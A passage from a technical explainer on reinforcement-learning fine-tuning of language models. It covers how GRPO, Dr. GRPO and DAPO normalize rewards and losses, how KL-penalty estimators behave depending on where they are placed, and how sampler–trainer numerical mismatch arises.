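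## How GRPO averages and scales its rewards

The Adam discrepancy was hidden in a library, but two seemingly minor details in GRPO's published objective can also change what a model learns. The objective divides each answer's loss by the number of tokens in the answer, and it divides the rewards by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether either division belongs there.

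### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. If the policy writes two wrong answers to the same problem, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and both get an advantage of −1, each token of the short answer has a weight of −1/100 and each token of the long one has a weight of −1/1,000. The penalty per token is therefore ten times larger for the short answer.

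Dividing by length matters even though the long answer has ten times as many tokens to penalize, because the textbook policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the answer's whole log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. At the first gradient step, dividing by length has the same effect as giving the short wrong answer an advantage of −0.01 and the long one −0.001. For right answers with an advantage of +1, the figures are +0.01 and +0.001. In effect, training favors short right answers over long right ones and long wrong answers over short wrong ones, so a policy that cannot solve a problem can still reduce its penalty by writing more.

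In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and offered it as a partial explanation for why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to GRPO, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. Many people took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason. The team also checked five open implementations of PPO, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided by response length, although PPO's objective does not call for it. They suspect this habit carried over from pretraining, where every sequence fills the same fixed context, so dividing by length only divides by a constant.

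Results from DeepSeek's model don't establish whether GRPO's averaging makes wrong answers longer. On 500 competition problems, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the base model's wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters and its right ones 621. After reinforcement learning, the averages were 8,206 and 4,965. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long both before and after training, probably because harder problems take more work and also produce more mistakes.

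### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times, and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one answer is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer's advantage is 2.65. If four are right, each right answer's advantage is 1.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation, $\sigma$ | $\sigma^2$ |
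|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard problems have a small divisor and so gain weight. Verma goes further and describes GRPO as emphasizing the nearly decided prompts most of all. That is true of the largest single advantage but misleading about the update as a whole, because a group with one large positive advantage also has seven small negative ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the total. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the update for that prompt at the first gradient step, leaving aside the division by length, is

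$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the right answers, and $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the wrong ones. Each of the $k$ right answers has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and GRPO averages over $G$ answers, so the coefficient of $\bar s_+$ is $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$. This equals $\sigma$ because $\sigma^2=k(G-k)/G^2$. Similarly, the coefficient of $\bar s_-$ is $-\sigma$. Without the division by $\sigma$, the coefficients would be $\sigma^2$ and $-\sigma^2$.

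An even split therefore has the largest coefficient with or without the division. A group with one right answer in eight has 66% of the even split's coefficient with the division and 44% without it, so the division makes the weighting more even but doesn't reverse it. The division also adds noise, because it gives lopsided groups relatively more weight, and with one right answer $\bar s_+$ is based on a single sample. If the gradients of different answers were unrelated random vectors, GRPO's update would be about equally long for every group with both right and wrong answers, because the squared advantages always add up to $G$. A lopsided group would then move the weights about as far as an even one, despite providing weaker evidence.

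Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on the goal, and a team that cares most about hard problems might want it. Bay and Yearick explain that, in large groups, training without the division maximizes the average success rate $p$, while training with it maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. With the division, an extra percentage point of success counts more than twice as much on a problem the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. In their simulation of 6,000 simplified prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them.

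Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to defend when rewards include partial credit. If fifteen attempts score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, the last gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it were the only success in sixteen. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trained agents to operate computers with partial-credit rewards, turned off the division for this reason. Adding rewards together creates a related problem. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix bugs, with two-thirds of the reward for passing unit tests and one-third for a score that favours necessary edits. When every program in a group passes, only the edit score varies, so standardizing the sum gives the same advantages as if the edit score were the only reward, whatever its weight. They therefore standardized the two rewards separately before combining them.

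### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Their code sums the loss over an answer's tokens and divides by a fixed constant, such as the maximum answer length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths with each method. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO's main benefit was that it wasted fewer tokens. Its wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

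In the same month, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a different set of fixes in *DAPO*. They had first tried to reproduce DeepSeek's result, but plain GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to only 30 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same base model. They dropped the KL penalty, kept the division by standard deviation, and changed four other parts of the recipe.

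One change was a token-level loss, which sums the loss over all tokens in a group and divides by the number of tokens. Each token of the two wrong answers above then has the same weight, −1/1,100. Yu and colleagues had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish or repetition, which the per-answer average hardly penalized.

They also raised PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. The policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens, had been collapsing, so answers to the same question were nearly identical. With the old limit, a token with probability 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanished. The new limit lets it rise to 0.0128, a tiny difference in one batch that accumulates over many.

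Dynamic sampling discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong and generates answers to new prompts until the batch is full. According to Bay and Yearick, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that the extra answers take computing time. The filter also distorts the baseline. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the groups of eight that the filter keeps have about 15% correct answers on average, so their mean is about three times the model's actual success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of error without removing it.

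The last change concerned answers that hit the length limit. Marking them wrong can punish sound reasoning that was cut off. Yu and colleagues first excluded these answers from the loss, then added a penalty that goes gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses half of its +1 reward.

| Recipe, each row adding to the one above | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
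|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| Exclude truncated answers from the loss | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Add the graduated length penalty | 41 | +3 |
| Use the token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| Add dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

The table shows a large total gain but is less reliable about how much each change contributed. Each score averages 32 passes over the problems, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. The order of the changes also matters, since dynamic sampling might have added more or less than 8 points if it had come first. The token-level loss, the change most directly related to length bias, added only one point, but the team kept it because it made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier.

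### What the controlled comparisons found

By mid-2025, the advice on scaling rewards was contradictory. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, Dr. GRPO doesn't divide at all, and other recipes use the standard deviation of the whole batch, much as OpenAI's whitening did. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested the options in one framework on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tests covered base models and "aligned" versions that had already been through post-training, and used easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 maths problems.

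On easy problems, nearly all answers soon became right, so the standard deviation of their rewards shrank towards zero and dividing by it destabilized training. On hard problems, the division made little difference. The most robust choice was to subtract the group's mean and divide by the batch's standard deviation. The divisor is then the same for every prompt in a batch, so it changes the size of the update without favouring any level of difficulty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the resulting recipe, Lite PPO, which combines this normalization with a token-level loss and did better than DAPO in the original tests.

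The method of scaling rewards made less difference in larger experiments. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's success rate on held-out problems to estimate separately how fast a recipe learns and where it levels off. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all gave similar results, and they chose the batch version because it was marginally better. *Magistral* (2025) also compared the three options and found no significant difference in scores or in the growth of answer length.

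These results fit the arithmetic. With eight answers per prompt, the standard deviation of a group containing both right and wrong answers only ranges from 0.33 to 0.5, so dividing by it cannot change the relative weights much. In a group of 64 the lowest value is 0.12, so the division may matter more. Adam also cancels most of the effect of any constant change in scale. Comparisons of the two methods are still easy to confound. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the standard deviation can shrink advantages nearly threefold in groups of eight, while dropping the length division raises the loss by a factor of 1,000 to 30,000. If the trainer also caps the size of the gradient, as many do, dropping the length division could make the cap apply at every step, and the experiment would no longer test length bias alone.

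The best way to average the loss seems to depend on the starting model. *Tricks or Traps?* found that the token-level loss helped base models, especially on hard data, but that GRPO's per-answer average usually worked better for aligned ones. One possible reason is that a token-level loss gives a 10,000-token answer a hundred times the total weight of a 100-token one, so a few long answers can dominate a batch. Khatri and colleagues found that giving each prompt equal weight led to the highest plateau in their first round of experiments. When they later put the per-answer average back into their finished recipe, it mostly changed the speed of learning, and the plateau stayed within 0.02, their margin of error from three repeated runs.

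The effects of DAPO's other parts also depend on the setting. Yu and colleagues gained two points on a base model by raising the clipping limit, but *Tricks or Traps?* reports that this helped aligned models, while it barely helped base models and sometimes hurt them. Excluding truncated answers helped when the length limit was 8,000 tokens, but much less when it was 20,000, where many of the truncated answers were endless repetition. On programming problems, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found that excluding every truncated answer made performance rise quickly and then fall. Training was more stable when they considered only truncated answers with no error or repetition, and excluded only some of those.

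The same team saw DAPO reach a higher peak than GRPO and then decline. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, DAPO finished ahead on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 20.4% to 19.3%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it was ahead on LeetCode problems and slightly behind on AtCoder problems. However, "DAPO" in these experiments meant only a higher clipping limit and no KL penalty. Khatri and colleagues used the name for a version that starts with a larger batch and drops unanimous groups without replacing them. Neither comparison used the full recipe that scored 50.

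Few studies repeat their runs with different seeds, and those that do give mixed support to Dr. GRPO. With three seeds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports 81.6% for Dr. GRPO and 75.5% for GRPO on MATH-500, with standard deviations below half a point. On AIME 2024 the two nearly tied, at 29.6% and 28.9%. They also nearly tied on AIME 2025 in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), which started from DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model already trained to reason at length. The MATH-500 gain is too large to be seed noise, but it has not carried over reliably to other tests and models.

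A single run can mislead. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compared Dr. GRPO with a sign-based rule for advantages on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With seed 42, the sign-based rule scored 93.6%, against 82.2% for Dr. GRPO. With the other four seeds, it scored between 82.6% and 84.6%, so the typical gain was about two points, not eleven. On a different dataset, it did worse than Dr. GRPO, with 29.3% against 32.3%. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of post-training methods also changes with model size.

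### When the code computes a different average

A team that chooses the right average may still not get it if its trainer uses gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients from separate pieces of a batch. Trainers often do this because long answers use a lot of memory. Suppose the trainer puts the two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens in separate pieces, averages the loss over the tokens in each piece, and then averages the pieces. Each token in the short answer then has a weight of −1/200, and each token in the long answer has a weight of −1/2,000. This is the same tenfold difference that GRPO's per-answer average produces, because the code is computing that average even though the setting is still called "token-level".

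Splitting a batch across GPUs can have the same effect, because the usual software averages the gradients from all GPUs equally. If filtering leaves six answers on one GPU and two on another, and each GPU averages over its own answers, each of the two counts three times as much as each of the six. To avoid this, the code must count the tokens or answers in the whole batch before computing any gradient, then divide the summed loss from each piece of the batch by that total. If the software then averages across GPUs, the code must also multiply by the number of GPUs. Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor removes the need to count tokens, as long as the code adds the pieces together instead of averaging unequal ones.

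"The whole batch" is also ambiguous. DAPO's formula divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's group, whereas other code divides by the number in the entire batch. If the answers to one problem total 1,000 tokens and those to another total 10,000, dividing by group gives each token in the first group ten times the weight of a token in the second. The average can also include or exclude unanimous groups. If 44% of groups are unanimous, excluding them makes the update 1.8 times as large, and this factor changes as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues tested both options and reached a higher plateau by excluding the unanimous groups.

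Padding can also affect the group statistics. The trainer in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) computes the group's mean and standard deviation separately at each token position and removes the padding only afterwards. Suppose two of four answers have ended by some position and are padded with zeros, while the other two each have a reward of 1. Those two are equally good, so their advantage there should be zero, but the padding raises it to 0.87.

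### Symptom, measurement and check

Length bias produces no error message. Its symptom is answers that keep getting longer after accuracy has levelled off, but this is at most suggestive, because answer length also varies with the model and the random seed. When Li and colleagues trained two generations of Qwen models with GRPO on the same programming data, answers from the Qwen3 models grew longer while those from the Qwen2.5 models stayed level or shrank. In *QLPO* (2026), GRPO's average answer length for a 7-billion-parameter model was 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076 across three seeds.

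It is more revealing to track the lengths of right and wrong answers separately during training, on a fixed set of problems. *R²PO* (2026) reports that over 100 steps of GRPO, right answers stayed at 212 tokens while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. This is the pattern expected from length bias, though the test had only 100 questions. For the standard deviation, it is useful to record its value in each group and the share of groups where it is zero. The share of truncated answers is worth plotting alongside these, because Khatri and colleagues found that runs usually became unstable when it reached 10% to 15%. In their stable 8-billion-parameter runs, it was mostly below 5%.

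An engineer can test the averaging and scaling code in isolation, without a trusted implementation to compare against, because the correct numbers follow from the chosen formula. The engineer can feed the loss function two made-up wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens and print the weight on each token. In a made-up group with one right answer in eight, the right answer should get an advantage of 2.65, or 2.47 if the code uses PyTorch's default standard deviation. The engineer can also compute the gradient of one saved batch several times, splitting it into pieces of different sizes and across different numbers of GPUs, and the results should agree except for rounding. If these checks pass, the code computes the intended average, but only a training comparison can show whether that average is a good choice. Such a comparison should change one divisor at a time, keep the size of the updates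 similar, and use several random seeds.

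## Placing and estimating the KL penalty

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, because a reward model's scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text. Drift can also cost the model fluency, or skills that the training task never exercises. The usual objective is therefore to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

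where $y$ is a response, $R(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model finds unlikely. An exact calculation would have to sum over every possible response, so code estimates the divergence from rollouts instead. Someone has to choose an estimate and a place to put it. Some combinations produce a penalty that does nothing, or even pushes the wrong way, while the logged divergence looks perfectly normal.

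### In the reward or in the loss

OpenAI's 2019 code subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token:

$$r_t=s_t-\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the reward model's score at the last token and zero at the others. In their 2023 post, Huang and colleagues give an example with three tokens, for which the reference model's log-probabilities are −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87. After a gradient step, the policy's are −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23, so the differences are −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. With $\beta=0.15$ and a score of 0.4, the rewards are +0.05, +0.01 and +0.30. The first two tokens get a small positive reward because the policy now assigns them lower probability than the reference model does. The post's own formula omits the minus sign, so implementing it literally would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model.

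The code treats this penalty as a fixed number, like the rest of the reward. It gives later rewards the same weight as immediate ones, so the penalty for any drift that follows from a token also counts against that token.

GRPO compares whole answers and has no per-token rewards. It adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, which keeps the penalty out of the advantage calculation. The trainer then differentiates the KL estimate itself, and this changes which estimates work.

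### The adaptive coefficient

The 2019 code also adjusts $\beta$ during training. After each batch of $n$ continuations, it applies the rule

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\left(1+\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\text{target}}-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)\cdot\frac{n}{\text{horizon}}\right)$$

With the stylistic tasks' target of 6, a horizon of 10,000 and 1,024 continuations per batch, each batch can change $\beta$ by at most 2%, so $\beta$ needs about 34 batches to double. A spike in KL divergence to 17.5, like the one in the GPT-2 XL run, raises $\beta$ no faster than a divergence of 7.2 does, so the controller can correct a slow drift but not a sudden spike.

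If a bug weakens the penalty, the controller raises $\beta$ to compensate, and the divergence may stay near its target, hiding the bug. Anyone using an adaptive coefficient should therefore plot $\beta$ as well as the divergence.

### Three estimates of the same number

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described three estimates that most libraries now offer. For a sampled token, let $r$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

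$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives A 0.25 and B 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144.

| Estimate | If the policy draws A ($r=0.5$) | If the policy draws B ($r=1.5$) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
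| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

$k_1$ is correct on average but noisy, and it is often negative even though the divergence never is. $k_2$ is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. $k_3$ adds $r-1$ to $k_1$, which cancels much of the noise. It also leaves the average unchanged, because $r$ averages exactly 1 under the policy.

Schulman tested the estimates on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. When the true divergence was 0.5, $k_2$ was 25% too high on average, while $k_3$ was still correct on average. He concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better. However, he was writing about measuring the divergence, which he noted is often used only as a diagnostic in reinforcement learning.

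### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

A trainer needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimate can have the right average without having the right gradient. The divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the weights affects it in two ways. It changes the estimate $f$ for each token, and it changes how often the policy draws that token:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla f(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]$$

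If the code puts $f$ in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term, because it treats the sampled tokens as fixed data. Putting $f$ in the reward instead gives only the second term, through the policy gradient.

For $k_1$, the first term is the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is always zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The second term is therefore the whole gradient, so $k_1$ gives the correct gradient on average when placed in the reward but adds only noise when placed in the loss.

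Differentiating $k_2$ gives $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the same as the second term for $k_1$. So $k_2$ gives the right gradient when it is in the loss, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL. Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1-r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ term averages to zero, leaving the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two models swapped.

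The two-token example confirms this. If the policy's only adjustable parameter is the logit of A, a small increase in that logit raises A's log-probability at a rate of 0.5 and lowers B's at the same rate. The correct gradient of the divergence is 0.275. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value lowers A's probability towards 0.25.

| Estimate and placement | Contribution from A | Contribution from B | Average gradient |
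|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.275 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.275 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.097 | −0.047 | 0.025 |

Putting $k_3$ in the reward is the most dangerous choice. Because $k_3$ is never negative, it penalizes even tokens that the policy uses less often than the reference model does, and making those tokens rarer increases the gap between the models. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the correct gradient is +0.198, but $k_3$ in the reward produces −0.202, which pushes the policy away from the reference model.

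Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, published this analysis of the loss placement and traced the problem to the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct and to GRPO's published pseudocode. They also showed that $k_3$ restrains the policy only by accident. The estimate $-\log r+\lambda(r-1)$, which equals $k_3$ when $\lambda=1$, has the right average for any $\lambda$, and someone measuring the divergence would choose $\lambda$ to reduce noise. In the loss, however, $\lambda$ scales the penalty, and setting it to zero removes the penalty. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) still describes adding the estimate directly to the loss as common.

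### How much the swap matters

When the policy is close to the reference model, the two divergences are nearly equal, so it hardly matters which one the trainer minimizes. When they are further apart, the intended divergence mainly penalizes the policy for writing what the reference model would not, while the swapped one mainly penalizes it for no longer writing what the reference model would. Suppose the reference model gives a right and a wrong answer equal probability, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. By Tang and Munos's formulas for the best policy under each penalty, the wrong answer ends up with a probability of 0.005% under the intended penalty and 4.8% under the swapped one.

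The strength of the pull toward the reference model also differs. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) plots it for a token with a probability of 0.25 under the reference model. If the policy has raised that probability to 0.9, the correct multiplier on the token's gradient is 1.28, while $k_3$ in the loss gives 0.72 and can never exceed 1. If the policy has lowered it to 0.01 and then samples the token, the correct multiplier is −3.2 and $k_3$ gives −24. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, these outsized updates make gradients noisy, which gradually degrades sample quality.

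Liu, Liu and colleagues also proved that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss are equivalent, and recommended either. Their proof treats a whole response as a single choice. Most code applies $k_2$ token by token, so each token's gradient accounts for the divergence at that token but not in the later text it leads to. Tang and Munos call this a partial gradient. Putting $k_1$ in the reward avoids this as long as each token's return includes the later penalties.

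### Reusing old rollouts

All of this assumes that the rollouts come from the current policy. After the first gradient step on a batch, they come from an older policy, so the penalty needs an importance ratio, as the reward does. If the penalty is in the reward, PPO's ratio already covers it. GRPO's published loss has no ratio on its KL term. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified and corrected this omission.

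*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the same correction, multiplying $k_3$ by the policy's current probability for the token divided by its old one. At the first step this ratio is exactly 1, so the loss has the same value with or without it. But the ratio depends on the model's weights, and its derivative supplies the missing term. In the two-token example, it adds 0.025 to 0.250, which gives the correct 0.275. If a programmer treats the ratio as a constant, as is reasonable for importance weights elsewhere in the code, the gradient at that step falls back to 0.250, but every printed number stays the same.

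The framework verl offers another fix, an option called "k3+". According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), this option returns the value of $k_3$ but backpropagates the gradient of $k_2$, which is correct only on samples from the current policy.

### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. With $k_1$ in the loss, the divergence grew, probably because the noise moved the policy at random. With $k_3$ in the loss, the divergence fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition maths. With $k_1$ in the loss, the policy drifted furthest for a given reward, whatever the value of $\beta$, as expected of a penalty with no effect. With $k_3$ in the loss, the reward at a given divergence was much the same as with the correct gradient.

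The difference was clearer with a larger gap between the models. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence alone, the model improved steadily with the correct gradient but only a little with $k_3$ in the loss. Accounting for each token's effect on later ones made learning faster still.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems, with fresh samples, five answers per problem and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. With $k_3$ in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every value. With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at some. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, and $k_1$ in the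 reward scored higher.

| Relative gain of $k_1$ in the reward over $k_3$ in the loss | Maths tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B ($\beta=0.05$) | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These gains seem to conflict with Tang and Munos's finding that the choice made little difference, but Tang and Munos compared runs at the same divergence, whereas Shah and colleagues compared them at the same $\beta$. A given $\beta$ need not restrain the policy equally under both methods. Since a smaller $\beta$ generally gave higher scores in these experiments, $k_1$ in the reward may have done better partly because it restrained the policy less.

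Another experiment makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. Putting $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, because each placement supplies the term the other lacks. With Qwen at $\beta=0.1$, Shah and colleagues found that this did better than $k_3$ in the loss alone and had the best results of all on the science tests. A plot of the scores against the measured divergence would still be useful.

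$k_2$ has had less testing. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared all three estimates as losses on Sudoku puzzles, using language models that fill in text in any order and can only approximate the text's probability. Training with $k_2$ was stable and reached the highest reward. This result may not carry over to ordinary language models, which can compute the probability exactly, because $k_3$ contains an exponential of the difference in log-probability, which magnifies any error in the approximation.

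### Whether to have a penalty at all

Removing the KL penalty, as DAPO does, is now common when training on maths and code. A program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less reason to keep the policy near the text the reward model was trained on. Learning to reason at length also requires the policy to move far from its starting point. Dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use. It also mostly improves scores in the available evidence. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, training without a penalty worked best. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics.

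The same report keeps the KL penalty in its objective and varies its strength by domain, because the model also trains on general tasks, where another model assigns the reward. The original argument for the penalty still holds for those tasks.

The penalty can also stabilize long or heavily asynchronous runs. Shah and colleagues trained two Qwen models on rollouts from outdated weights. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, even though neither gives an exact gradient in that setting. For long runs, Liu, Liu and colleagues point to ProRL, a recipe that uses $k_2$ in the loss and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the policy can move far from its starting point as long as it does so gradually.

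Zhang, Liu and colleagues also update the reference model during training. After 400 steps with Qwen3-4B, one version of their method scored 50.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 44.7% for DAPO and 33.5% for GRPO. They changed the clipping as well as the penalty, so the gain cannot be attributed to the penalty alone, but the result shows that a recipe with a penalty can beat one without. Unlike OpenAI's penalty, a penalty whose reference model keeps being updated limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far, so it offers little protection against a policy that slowly learns to exploit a reward model.

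### Symptom, measurement and check

The symptoms depend on the combination of estimate and placement. Putting $k_3$ in the reward tends to wreck the run, so someone will notice. A run with $k_1$ in the loss looks like one without a penalty, perhaps a little less stable. A run with $k_3$ in the loss looks healthy but may score a few points lower. Reading the configuration file may not reveal the problem, because the estimate and its placement are often separate settings. In the framework SkyRL, for example, "k1" is the right choice when the penalty is in the reward, but it would effectively disable the penalty in the loss.

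Testing whether the KL penalty works requires measuring how the divergence changes with $\beta$, because a single curve can be ambiguous. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* advises that a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. A moderate one, however, could come from a working penalty or from a low learning rate. Two short runs, one with ten times the $\beta$ of the other, will distinguish these cases. If the penalty works, the policy should stay clearly closer to the reference model in the run with the larger $\beta$.

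$k_1$ is worth logging alongside $k_3$. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* warns that $k_1$ can be negative by chance, but if it stays negative over many batches, the tokens were probably not sampled from the policy that the code is scoring. $k_3$ cannot reveal this problem because it remains non-negative on tokens from another source, even though it no longer estimates either divergence, as PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* explains. Suppose the sampler in the two-token example actually drew A only 20% of the time. $k_1$ would average −0.19, which is impossible for a KL divergence, while $k_3$ would average a plausible 0.11.

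To test the penalty alone, an engineer can set every reward to zero and train, which should reduce the divergence. The policy has to start out different from the reference model, because when the two are identical the correct gradient is zero and a broken penalty can pass the test. A quicker check is to run the two-token example through the real penalty code, weighting each token by its probability. The gradient should be 0.275, and a result of 0, 0.250 or 0.025 identifies the mistake. To test the importance ratio, the engineer can repeat the calculation with tokens from an older policy that drew A 20% of the time. The gradient should still be 0.275, whereas $k_2$ in the loss without a ratio gives 0.232.

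## When the sampler and the trainer compute different probabilities

Importance ratios and KL estimates are wrong when the tokens come from a different policy than the one the code is scoring. In most pipelines this happens to a small degree with every token, because the sampler and the trainer are separate programs that compute different probabilities even though they use the same weights and implement the same mathematical function. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM with FSDP and found some tokens that had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP. This *training–inference mismatch* is tiny for most tokens, and many runs tolerate it. In other runs, the reward rises normally for hundreds of steps and then collapses. Researchers disagree about whether the numerical errors or the optimizer is responsible.

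### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can move a logit in that range by 0.06. For a token with a probability of 0.5, this changes the log-probability by about 0.03.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. GPU programs usually keep running totals at higher precision, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. Two correct programs can therefore give different results if they add in different orders. The sampler and trainer usually do, because the sampler produces one token at a time while the trainer processes whole answers in parallel. Even a single GPU program, or *kernel*,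 may divide up its work differently when the batch size changes, so the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities depending on what else is in the batch.

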